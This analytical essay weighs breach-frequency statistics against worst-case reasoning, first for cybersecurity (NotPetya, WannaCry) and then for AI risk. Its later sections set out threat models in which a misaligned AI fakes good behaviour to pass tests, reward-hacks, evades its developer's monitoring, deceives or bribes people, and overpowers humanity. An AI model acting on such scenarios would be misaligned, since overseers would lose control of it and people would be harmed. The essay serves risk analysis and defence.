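The sceptic treats how often attackers use a method as a guide to how much harm it does. People who worry about catastrophe reply that one disaster can outweigh any number of ordinary breaches. Both sides can state their case using expected loss, which is the probability of an event times the damage it does, summed over all classes of attack.

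### How a rare class can carry most of the loss

IBM (2026) puts the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 breaches cost $5 million each, and the other one, from a rare class, costs $10 billion. The ordinary breaches cost about $5 billion in total, so the rare class accounts for 0.1% of the breaches and two-thirds of the loss.

A survey could easily miss the rare class. IBM's average comes from 602 breached organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million* (2026). A random sample of that size would have a 55% chance (0.999⁶⁰²) of including no breach from that class. If it included none, the survey would report an average of $5 million when the true average was about $15 million.

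This example assumes we know how common the rare class is. If nobody has ever seen the class, 22,000 breaches could show at most, on generous assumptions, that it causes fewer than about one breach in 7,300. The table shows how much such a class would add to the expected cost of a breach, which is otherwise about $5 million. The last column is for damage roughly equal to the world's yearly economic output.

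| Share of breaches from the unseen class | If each costs $10 billion | If each costs $1 trillion | If each costs $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 7,300 | $1.4 million | $137 million | $13.7 billion |
| 1 in a million | $10,000 | $1 million | $100 million |
| 1 in a billion | $10 | $1,000 | $100,000 |

We can't tell from the breach record which row is right. If the class causes one breach in a million, there is a 98% chance that a set of 22,000 breaches includes none from that class. If it causes one in a billion, the chance is over 99.99%. A set with no such breaches is therefore almost equally likely in both cases, yet the expected losses differ by a factor of a thousand.

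People who argue from the worst case can't choose the row either, because anyone can make an unseen class of attack dominate the total by assuming enough damage. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that a book predicting human extinction from AI lacks the evidence to support its title. They have a stake because they run an AI company, but it is reasonable to ask where a tail probability comes from. Still, a lack of evidence that the probability is high doesn't show that it is low.

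### The costliest attacks used known methods

Two famous attacks from 2017, among the costliest on record, did not use a new class of attack. This is evidence against the claim that great damage usually requires one.

WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself, struck in May. eWeek reports that it was the first wide use of EternalBlue, a Windows exploit allegedly created by the US National Security Agency and stolen by a group called the Shadow Brokers. Microsoft had patched the flaw in March, but many organisations had not installed the patch.

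NotPetya followed on 27 June. CISA's *Petya Ransomware* (2017) describes how it worked.

1. By mid-April the attackers had broken into the development systems of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax-accounting program. They later used it to deliver the malware to its users.
2. On each computer, the malware stole login details with a modified version of a tool called Mimikatz.
3. It used these details and ordinary Windows administration tools to get into other computers on the network.
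4. It also attacked computers that lacked the March patch, using EternalBlue and a similar exploit.
5. It encrypted the victim's files and, if it had administrator rights, made the whole computer unusable.

CISA found that in most cases NotPetya spread most effectively through stolen login details. Smarter MSP dates Mimikatz, a tool for stealing such details, to 2011 and says it put even patched computers at risk. Patching alone would therefore not have stopped NotPetya, although defenders knew about these methods. The malware posed as ransomware, but Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) explains that its creators designed it so that paying would not restore the files.

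Estimates of the damage from NotPetya vary widely. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review* cites a total of $1.2 billion for companies that had reported losses by late 2017. Later figures for six of the biggest victims add up to about $2.3 billion, including $870 million for the drug company Merck. The usual figure of $10 billion is a White House estimate. If it is right, NotPetya cost as much as 2,000 average breaches.

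The events of late 2026 look similar. In October, researchers announced two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, that could let an outsider take control of a server. Sundararajan, in *Black October*, explains that these were memory-safety flaws, and that people had raised the possibility of such an attack in 2004 but could not get one to work until AI helped them. That same month, thieves stole $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 10 Cyber-Attacks of 2026* (2026) reports that they deceived several of its software engineers over months and also used "zero-day malware", which it does not describe further. Adam Meyers of the security firm CrowdStrike said that AI had not produced new attack paths or novel exploits (quoted in Wilson, *What happened in Black October?*, 2026).

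So the rare, expensive events in the loss calculation have not required a new class of attack. But NotPetya is also a problem for the sceptic, because it used the same methods as many intrusions that cost a few million dollars or less. It did far more damage because it spread automatically and its creators wanted to destroy data rather than earn money. Statistics on how often attackers use each method would not have shown this difference.

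The costliest attacks are also few, and even a $10 billion loss is a hundredth the size of the smaller catastrophe in the table. These attacks are therefore weak evidence about what a disaster on that scale would require.

### Schneier on worst cases and on finding flaws

In *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010), the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier makes the best-known case against planning around disasters. He objects to imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. He argues that this ignores the benefits of an action, puts what people can imagine ahead of what they know, and requires anyone who proposes an action to prove that disaster is impossible, which nobody can do. The same reasoning can also support either side of a question. For example, a nuclear power station might melt down, but without it society might run out of power and collapse.

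These are good objections to treating a disaster as certain. They are weaker against someone who multiplies the damage by a probability, provided that person has one to use. A reader of the essay replied in a comment that nearly unique events have no known probability distribution, and that inventing one is worse than admitting ignorance. The reader cited the elegant formulas that banks used to price mortgage investments before the financial crisis.

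Another commenter pointed out that even a correct estimate of expected loss isn't enough to decide what to do. A comet hitting North America would be among the worst disasters, but spending money on it makes no sense if no defence would work. The useful comparison is how much each extra dollar or hour of work would reduce expected loss. It still depends on the tail probability, but it rules out some demands made by people who argue from the worst case, because a terrible outcome justifies an action only if the action would help.

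Schneier also encourages people to look for unlikely failures. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), he writes that engineers think about how to make things work, while security professionals think about how to make them fail. In one of his examples, a student collected her car from a dealership by giving only her surname, and realised that a thief could do the same. Whether the dealership should change its procedure is a separate question, which depends on things like its insurance.

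The two essays are compatible. Thinking like an attacker reveals possible failures, and weighing costs and probabilities shows which ones deserve attention. But the weighing can only rank failures that somebody has thought of.

### Yudkowsky on failures that a search can find

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, borrows Schneier's term in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist. The professional explains why a failure that is extremely rare in normal use can still be dangerous.

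Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰, possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of these make the program misbehave, a random input has a one in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of doing so. At a billion random inputs per second, the program would almost certainly not fail before the end of the universe. An attacker who understands the program might find one of the bad inputs anyway.

Yudkowsky adds that the search is the important part, not the malice. The laboratory optimisers are evidence for this, since they exploited flaws without any wish to cheat. A failure rate measured when nothing is searching for flaws can therefore be a very poor guide to the rate when something is.

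Yudkowsky recommends defences that depend on fewer assumptions. A programmer who worries about stolen passwords might hide the password file, then encrypt it, then hide the key. Each step blocks one attack the programmer has imagined. A better solution is to store only hashes of the passwords, so that anyone who reads the file, however they got to it, can't simply log in with what it contains. Yudkowsky wants AI developers to reason the same way. They should have an AI system stop after a set amount of improvement until a person has checked it, rather than rely on a guess about how fast it could improve itself.

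The philanthropist asks, as a sceptic would, whether defenders should mainly guard against people choosing "password" as their password, since that is more likely than the supposedly far-fetched danger. The professional answers, "You have to do both," which is little help to someone without the resources for both. The exchange also uses a buffer overflow as its far-fetched danger, though the sceptic would put that near the top of the list of known problems.

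A better answer, as in the password example, is to make one design change that blocks many failures at once, including some that nobody has thought of. The designer then doesn't need to know how likely each failure is. The patch that stopped Meltdown was a defence of this kind, since researchers had designed it for another purpose. Such a change still has drawbacks, and nobody knows in advance how many unforeseen failures it will block.

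### When it makes sense to assume the worst about AI

Shlegeris argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that AI safety researchers confuse several different reasons for assuming the worst. He made the same mistake until shortly before he wrote the essay.

One reason is that a misaligned AI may search for a plan that its human overseers won't recognise as harmful. Blocking most such plans then achieves little, because the AI can choose one that remains. Here Shlegeris agrees with Yudkowsky that it is no comfort if only a tiny share of possible actions would be disastrous.

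Training a model is different because gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a model in small steps to improve its score and does not search for dangerous models. If half the models it might produce were safe, developers would have a 50% chance of getting a safe one. The risk would then depend on how common dangerous models are, so frequencies are the right thing to ask about, if anyone can measure them.

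Shlegeris also points out that many unlikely failures can add up. He doesn't think it very likely that a terrorist will get a job labelling training data and corrupt it, but he thinks there are probably 100 scenarios that are about as plausible. If each independently had a 0.5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 39%. A sceptic who dismisses rare classes one at a time could therefore be wrong about them as a group.

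Another of his reasons applies even to people who think disaster is unlikely. He suggests modelling the chance of success, *p*, as an S-shaped (logistic) function of how much progress researchers have made compared with how hard the problem is. The benefit of a little more progress is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when the odds are even but only about 0.01 when the chance of success is 99% or 1%. The same work is therefore about 25 times as valuable in a world where the odds are even. This advantage disappears if such worlds are less than a twenty-fifth as likely as those where success is 99% certain. The argument therefore still depends on how likely each kind of world is, and breach data don't contain that information.

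### Pope's objection to the comparison with security

In *My objections to “We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope rejects the comparison between computer security and AI more directly. He thinks machine learning is unlike other fields, with results so strange that intuitions from elsewhere are likely to mislead. This objection also applies to the sceptic, who can't use the breach record to show that unimagined AI failures are rare if computer security is a poor model for AI.

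Pope's main argument is that a developer trying to give an AI good values usually has no opponent. A security product that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers will adapt to it. Gradient descent doesn't change to defeat a training technique, so one that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time won't fail in this way. Pope considers such a technique very close to a full solution.

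A 1% failure rate is reassuring only if people can recover from the failures. The risk also depends on how often developers use the technique. If they used it to train 100 models and the failures were independent, there would be a 63% chance of at least one failure. Failures probably wouldn't be independent, though, and most might be harmless or easy to notice.

Training can lead to reward hacking even without an opponent. Pope advises developers to avoid instilling bad habits in an AI by not rewarding it for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, since developers often use learned reward systems without knowing exactly how they work.

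He also accepts that a serious enough failure would produce an opponent, the misaligned AI itself. He replies that this future AI can't sabotage today's research, and that developers should aim not to create it. This is a fair defence of using failure rates to judge training methods, but it doesn't extend to judging whether a system's safeguards would hold if the training had already failed.

### When past frequencies are a good guide

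Frequencies work well when there are many similar cases. Companies receive huge numbers of similar phishing emails, for example, and can measure how many succeed. Nobody has comparable data on AI systems more capable than any yet built.

Comparing risks by expected loss also requires that the losses be recoverable. Suppose one company has a 10% chance each year of losing $5 million, and another has a 1% chance of losing $50 million. Both have an expected loss of $500,000 a year. But if losing $50 million would bankrupt the second company, it has a 63% chance of failing within a century. Expected loss leaves out this difference, so it can understate the case for preventing an irrecoverable loss.

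Finally, attackers need to behave much as they did when the data were collected, and this is becoming less true even of ordinary crime. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* cites Google's finding that AI has doubled the monthly rate of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities this year. It also describes a test in which researchers at the security firm Claroty, with AI assistance, developed working exploits for supermarket refrigeration systems in 28 minutes, for about $6 in AI costs. Attackers had recently tampered with the same systems in French supermarkets. Last year's frequencies are weak evidence of how common such attacks will be now that the exploits cost so little to develop.

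### What to fix first

Breach data still support fixing known flaws first, even for someone who cares only about catastrophes. NotPetya and WannaCry both exploited a flaw that already had a patch, and Anthropic's models broke into real organisations with basic techniques. Defenders can also find and fix known flaws with the most confidence.

Many organisations are not yet focusing on using AI to find and manage vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher* (2026) reports that half of the breached organisations in IBM's study used AI agents in their security centres, but only 18% of those used them for this purpose.

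Defenders can put known flaws first and still work on other protections. They usually patch the most dangerous flaws early, so each further hour of patching tends to prevent less harm, and eventually a more general defence becomes a better use of time. After NotPetya, CISA recommended the patch along with backups, limits on administrator rights and separation between parts of a network. The last three limit the damage however an intruder gets in.

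The shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million to NotPetya. According to Smarter MSP, it got its systems back thanks to a single backup in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline before the attack. That backup would have been just as useful if NotPetya had spread through a new class of flaw.

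## Whether a misaligned AI would need an unknown kind of attack

Comparing a misaligned AI with hackers mixes up two questions. The first is what means such a system would use against the world, whether stolen passwords and bribes or something nobody has thought of. The second is whether its training could go wrong in a way nobody has listed, leaving developers with a misaligned system despite good test results. Breach records and attackers' budgets are relevant only to the first question. No attacker is choosing between routes when training fails, so the price of hacking tools doesn't affect how often training fails.

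A model's misalignment can have a new cause even if its attack is familiar, and the reverse is also possible. A model could become misaligned for a reason no researcher foresaw, then steal money with a guessed password. Training could also fail in a familiar way, for example by rewarding a model for cheating on tests, and the model could then escape its test environment with a new kind of attack. So even proof that AI systems always attack in familiar ways wouldn't show whether developers' tests can catch a misaligned one.

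### Training failures that tests might miss

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *AGI Ruin* that many failures will not appear until AI systems are dangerous. His example is a system that behaves well only to convince its developers that it is aligned. A weak model can't do this because it doesn't understand its developers well enough. He says that if we know nothing else about the order in which problems appear, our best guess is that this one falls in the middle, so about half of the problems will first appear after it, when good behaviour in a test would prove little.

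The figure of one half is an unmeasured default for someone who doesn't know the order, but his practical point doesn't depend on it. Developers can reproduce a future problem early in the laboratory only if they have predicted it. They also can't safely test how a system behaves when it has a real chance of defeating them, because the test would be as dangerous as the real event.

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, compared AI training with evolution. Evolution gave people a taste for food that helped them survive, and an observer of early humans would have seen them eating more or less what kept them healthy. The trouble came much later, when people could make unlimited tasty food. Soares says an observer would have had to know what to look for to see it coming.

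In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Yudkowsky, alignment researcher Christiano (2022) calls evolution a weak analogy for AI training because developers can shape training deliberately. He prefers the analogy of animal breeding. He thinks people carefully bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly across the range of behaviour we see today, though the method might fail at abilities far beyond that. He also expects developers to keep training models as their abilities grow, which would avoid a sudden leap from safe conditions to dangerous ones. He adds that researchers can already study models that fake good behaviour, and that solving this problem will allow them to see the problems that come later.

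Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first try that could end in catastrophe, but he rejects the claim that earlier failures can teach them little. Ofria's digital organisms give each side some support. They copied themselves slowly only when he tested them, so the test missed the problem, but he fixed it after several attempts. AI developers might not get several attempts if a misaligned system had the means to stop them.

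### How a misaligned AI differs from ordinary attackers

Suppose training has failed and produced a system at least as good as human experts at planning, research and hacking. The table compares that system with the criminals behind most recorded breaches.

| | Ordinary criminal | Capable misaligned AI | Means this favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | Money | Something people would prevent if they could | Whatever is most likely to work |
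| Cost of research | High, because skilled labour is scarce | Low, if many copies can work at once | New, slightly |
| Number of attempts | Many, since most failures cost little | Few, once people are alert | Known |
| Need for secrecy | Until the money arrives | Until people can no longer shut it down | Either |
| Range of targets | Anyone who can be robbed | Anyone for money and servers, but also particular safeguards | Known for resources, new for safeguards |
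| Knowledge of watched routes | Mostly guesswork | Published defences, perhaps its developer's own | Known, while any route is unwatched |

Criminals drop a target when attacking it would take more money and effort than the likely gain justifies. For an AI system whose aims people would block, escaping their control could be worth almost any amount of either. Such a system would lack the main reason criminals have for not developing new classes of attack, but that alone would not give it a reason to prefer a new class to a stolen password that works.

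Cheap research could also let thousands of copies of a model pursue an idea that no company would pay a human team to investigate, but they would usually find ordinary flaws first.

A spammer whose message is blocked can send another, but if people catch an AI system attacking its developer, they may shut it down and inspect every similar system. This gives the system a reason to use methods that have worked before. The reason is weaker if the system can practise on a copy of the target or if its failures look like innocent bugs. Some attempts also go unnoticed. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into by accident had not detected the break-in.

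In its need for secrecy, a misaligned AI would most resemble a human spy, who may need to stay hidden for years. Spies have stayed hidden both by using valid accounts and by using new techniques, such as Stuxnet's.

Whether an attacker needs a new kind of attack probably depends most on its range of targets. If one company is well defended, a criminal can rob another, and an AI system that needed money or servers could do the same. But the system can't choose a more careless developer to monitor it. If its developer had blocked every known technical way to escape, the system would have to find a new one, persuade an employee to help, or wait. The attackers in Operation Triangulation were in a similar position when they reached the iPhone's hardware protection.

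A language model has also been trained on much of the published research on detecting attacks, and one that works as a programmer inside an AI company may have seen the monitoring code. This knowledge would help it most in finding a familiar route that nobody watches. It would have reason to look for a new route only if all the familiar ones were watched.

These differences suggest that a misaligned AI would more likely gather resources by known means, though it could plausibly use new ones at a few well-guarded steps. Whether it did would depend largely on how far its abilities exceeded those of people.

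### The case for known means

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no smarter than people could overpower humanity through their numbers. He assumes that the systems have this aim and cooperate with one another, and asks only whether they would succeed.

His estimate of their numbers depends on how much more computation it takes to train a model than to run it. Using figures adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10³⁰/10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could also run 300 million copies for a year each, which is over a thousand times the number of people who work for Google. If a copy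 took ten times as much computation to run, there could still be 30 million.

Most of what follows has precedents among human criminals and rebels. The copies earn money through trading or research. They deceive, blackmail or make deals with people, who then rent servers and buy property for them. They find and exploit security holes in the systems of the company that runs them to make it look as if they are doing their assigned work. Meanwhile most of them behave well, as a discontented population does before a revolution, because isolated attacks would give people a reason to shut down the servers.

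Karnofsky thinks that keeping human-level AI to a small number of computers would not remove the danger, because a single escaped system could rent the computing power left unused and copy itself. He borrows the phrase "dry tinder" for this situation.

In the later, less ordinary stages of Karnofsky's scenario, the AI systems develop advanced weapons, build military robots or take control of other people's equipment. Some of that research might well produce new means of attack, so the scenario begins with known means but may not be limited to them.

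*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* removes more of the exotic assumptions. Many people doubt that AI will become vastly cleverer than humans, and many doubt that anyone can build nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines assembled from individual molecules. A scenario that depends on both seems even less likely to them. The essay therefore assumes, for the sake of argument, that neither is possible and examines whether AI could still threaten human survival. Its scenario still requires robots to run the infrastructure. People would have to build many of those robots first, which might give them time to notice a problem.

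### The case for unknown means

Yudkowsky expects a system much more capable than people to use methods they can't anticipate. In his usual example, from *AGI Ruin*, the AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the results. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds machines that spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. He offers this as a lower bound on what such a system could do. Even this plan starts with a mail order and bribery or persuasion, and only the technology is new.

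More generally, Yudkowsky argues that a powerful AI will search among options people never consider, and that its plans will rely on facts they don't know. Seeing a plan in advance might not help. Someone from the thirteenth century could study the design of an air conditioner and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design depends on physical laws nobody knew then. Yudkowsky thinks we understand our own minds about as poorly, and he sees optical illusions and hypnosis as hints of weaknesses that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) could exploit.

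He also points to AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. This is good evidence that a program can go beyond what people know. But the rules of Go are fixed and fully known, and a program can easily play millions of games. Building nanotechnology would require working in the physical world, where, as Yudkowsky says, a million failed attempts would be impractical. He infers that a system able to build it must be very good at applying what it has learned to new situations. Such a system might instead need a long series of experiments, in laboratories that people could notice.

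Yudkowsky and Soares defend a similar view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its chapter "We'd Lose" addresses the objection that they are imagining impossible technology, according to the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*. The supplement also discusses what an advanced AI might realistically develop.

### The chess argument

People who doubt that AI could defeat humanity often ask exactly how it would do so. A common reply is that we can predict that a stronger chess player will win without being able to predict the moves. The Arbital article *Vingean uncertainty* explains this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play just as well by making those moves. So once its programmers had made it better than any person, they could no longer predict its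 moves, though they still knew it would try to win.

Arbital then describes a program that picks moves at random, using the probabilities you would give to Deep Blue's possible moves. Your predictions for the next move are the same for both programs, but you should react differently to a surprise. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if the random program makes it, but probably a good move for reasons you missed if Deep Blue does. Similarly, security analysts can usually dismiss an odd entry in breach data as a collection error, but they should be much slower to dismiss odd behaviour by a very capable AI.

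However, a move can be unpredictable even if it is of a known kind. A weak chess player knows every legal move and still loses to a stronger one. Similarly, an AI system could surprise everyone by its choice among known kinds of attack. To conclude that it would use a new kind, we also need Yudkowsky's claim that the world contains many exploitable rules that people don't know. That claim is plausible for human psychology but less plausible for a small, well-understood piece of software. Arbital accepts that a superior player may have no advantage in a domain so simple and closed that people already know the best play.

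*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that the chess program Stockfish doesn't understand every position better than every human, even though its rating is over 800 points above the human record. AI might likewise win control of the future without being superior in every field.

Ordinary chess also starts with equal pieces, whereas people would start with nearly all the money, weapons and power stations. A closer comparison is chess at odds, in which the stronger player starts with pieces missing. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 slow games in which a program without one of its rooks played people with an average rating of 2166, some of them masters. The program won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. It won through complicated tactics that masters can usually spot given enough time, so it didn't need a new kind of chess.

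In games lasting a few minutes, the program did about as well against top-50 grandmasters, whose average rating was 2714. Leela Chess Zero estimates that playing slow games improved strong humans' play by about 600 rating points. A big enough handicap also lets humans win. Strong grandmasters can beat the program even in fast games when it gives up its queen in return for a knight, though ordinary grandmasters can't, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026).

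Greater skill can therefore make up for a large disadvantage, but not for an unlimited one. Nobody knows what size of chess handicap corresponds to humanity's head start. Chess is also a poor guide to how long that head start would last, because a misaligned AI might be able to buy resources it lacked at the start or bribe people on the other side, and a chess program can do neither.

### Doubts about both paths

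*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites critics who think the complexity of the world limits how far ahead any intelligence can predict. One of them, Lawrence, observes that uncertainty accumulates quickly when people forecast a series of events. That uncertainty is a serious problem for a plan with many untested steps, such as building nanotechnology in secret. It matters less for making money or recruiting allies, because an AI system could adjust its plans as it went.

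A different objection to Karnofsky's path is that states and criminal gangs already have money, persuasion and hacking, and none of them has taken over the world. They have never had hundreds of millions of skilled workers with a single aim, but Karnofsky's claim that AI systems would share one is an assumption. If the AI systems didn't cooperate with each other, people could use some of them to watch the others. Yudkowsky thinks very advanced systems could make binding deals by examining each other's code. Christiano doubts that early systems could do this, because their code will be too messy. He adds that developers can train AI systems to find faults in one another's proposals, so they needn't rely on any system's goodwill.

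Christiano nevertheless thinks there is a good chance that AI systems will deliberately and permanently disempower humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He disagrees with Yudkowsky mostly about what would come first. He argues that developers constantly train models to do impressive things, so training should weed out a model that hides its abilities. Before any system could build nanotechnology, others would have done things only slightly less impressive. By then, he writes, AI systems would either have killed people in "more boring ways" or have greatly advanced human research.

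He doesn't rule out unfamiliar methods. His list of difficulties includes an AI that tampers with sensors by exploiting facts no human knows, so that people couldn't recognise the tampering even after studying it for a very long time.

*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) traces the dispute partly to different expectations about how fast AI will improve. If AI improves over several years, known kinds of attack will probably become sufficient before new ones are available, and people may see some attempts fail. If its abilities jump very suddenly, a system might have new kinds of attack available before any AI has seriously tried the known ones.

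### What known means would imply for defence

If Karnofsky is right that known means are enough, the sceptic would be right about attack classes, but the danger would be no smaller, because people who lose control of their computers to a stolen password lose as much as they would to an attack nobody had imagined. Defenders could still use the breach record to decide where to work. They could patch faster, protect logins, check who is renting large amounts of computing power and restrict what AI systems can reach. Christiano suggests that aligned AI systems could help by using up the "free energy" in the world, meaning the opportunities that a misaligned system might use to grow explosively.

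How much this can reduce the risk depends on whether an unlisted route also exists. Suppose an AI system can try ten known routes, and defenders block each one independently with the same probability. Suppose it can also try one unlisted route, which has a 5% chance of working whatever the defenders do.

| Chance of blocking each known route | Chance that a known route works | Chance that any route works |
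|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 67% |
| 99% | 10% | 14% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 6% |

In the first row, almost all the risk comes from known routes, so the sceptic's priorities are right. By the last row, most of it comes from the unlisted route, and more work on known routes would hardly help. The numbers are invented, and real defenders may never get near the last row, because some known routes, such as bribing an employee, can't be patched.

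Closing known routes of attack doesn't make a training failure less likely, but it can limit the damage. Restricting what a system can reach is useful regardless of what caused the misalignment.

### Evidence that would favour each view

The test suggested earlier, with the familiar routes closed, would help settle whether a misaligned AI would use known kinds of attack or new ones. If capable models kept finding the one familiar route that testers had overlooked, or tried to talk a simulated employee into helping, that would support Karnofsky's picture. Yudkowsky's would look more likely if they found attacks that experts couldn't place in any existing class, or if an AI system designed a complicated new technology that worked after very few experiments. The incidents of 2026 fit known kinds of attack better, but the models in Anthropic's cases mostly had easy targets and were following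 instructions to break in.

For training, the relevant evidence is how developers discover misbehaviour. Christiano's confidence in experiments would be justified if tests written in advance caught nearly all of it, and if small models showed mild forms of the misbehaviour later seen in larger ones. Yudkowsky predicts that many problems will appear at about the same time after a sharp gain in ability. If that happened, or if developers kept finding new kinds of misbehaviour by accident, that would suggest their lists were missing a lot.

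A sceptic can still fairly say that nanotechnology scenarios rest on argument rather than observation, and that an AI's first steps would probably look familiar. Karnofsky's estimate and the chess argument both assume a system that is already hostile, so neither helps estimate how likely training is to produce one. A sceptic may think that outcome very unlikely, but the evidence has to come from research on training, because hackers' choice of methods has no bearing on it.
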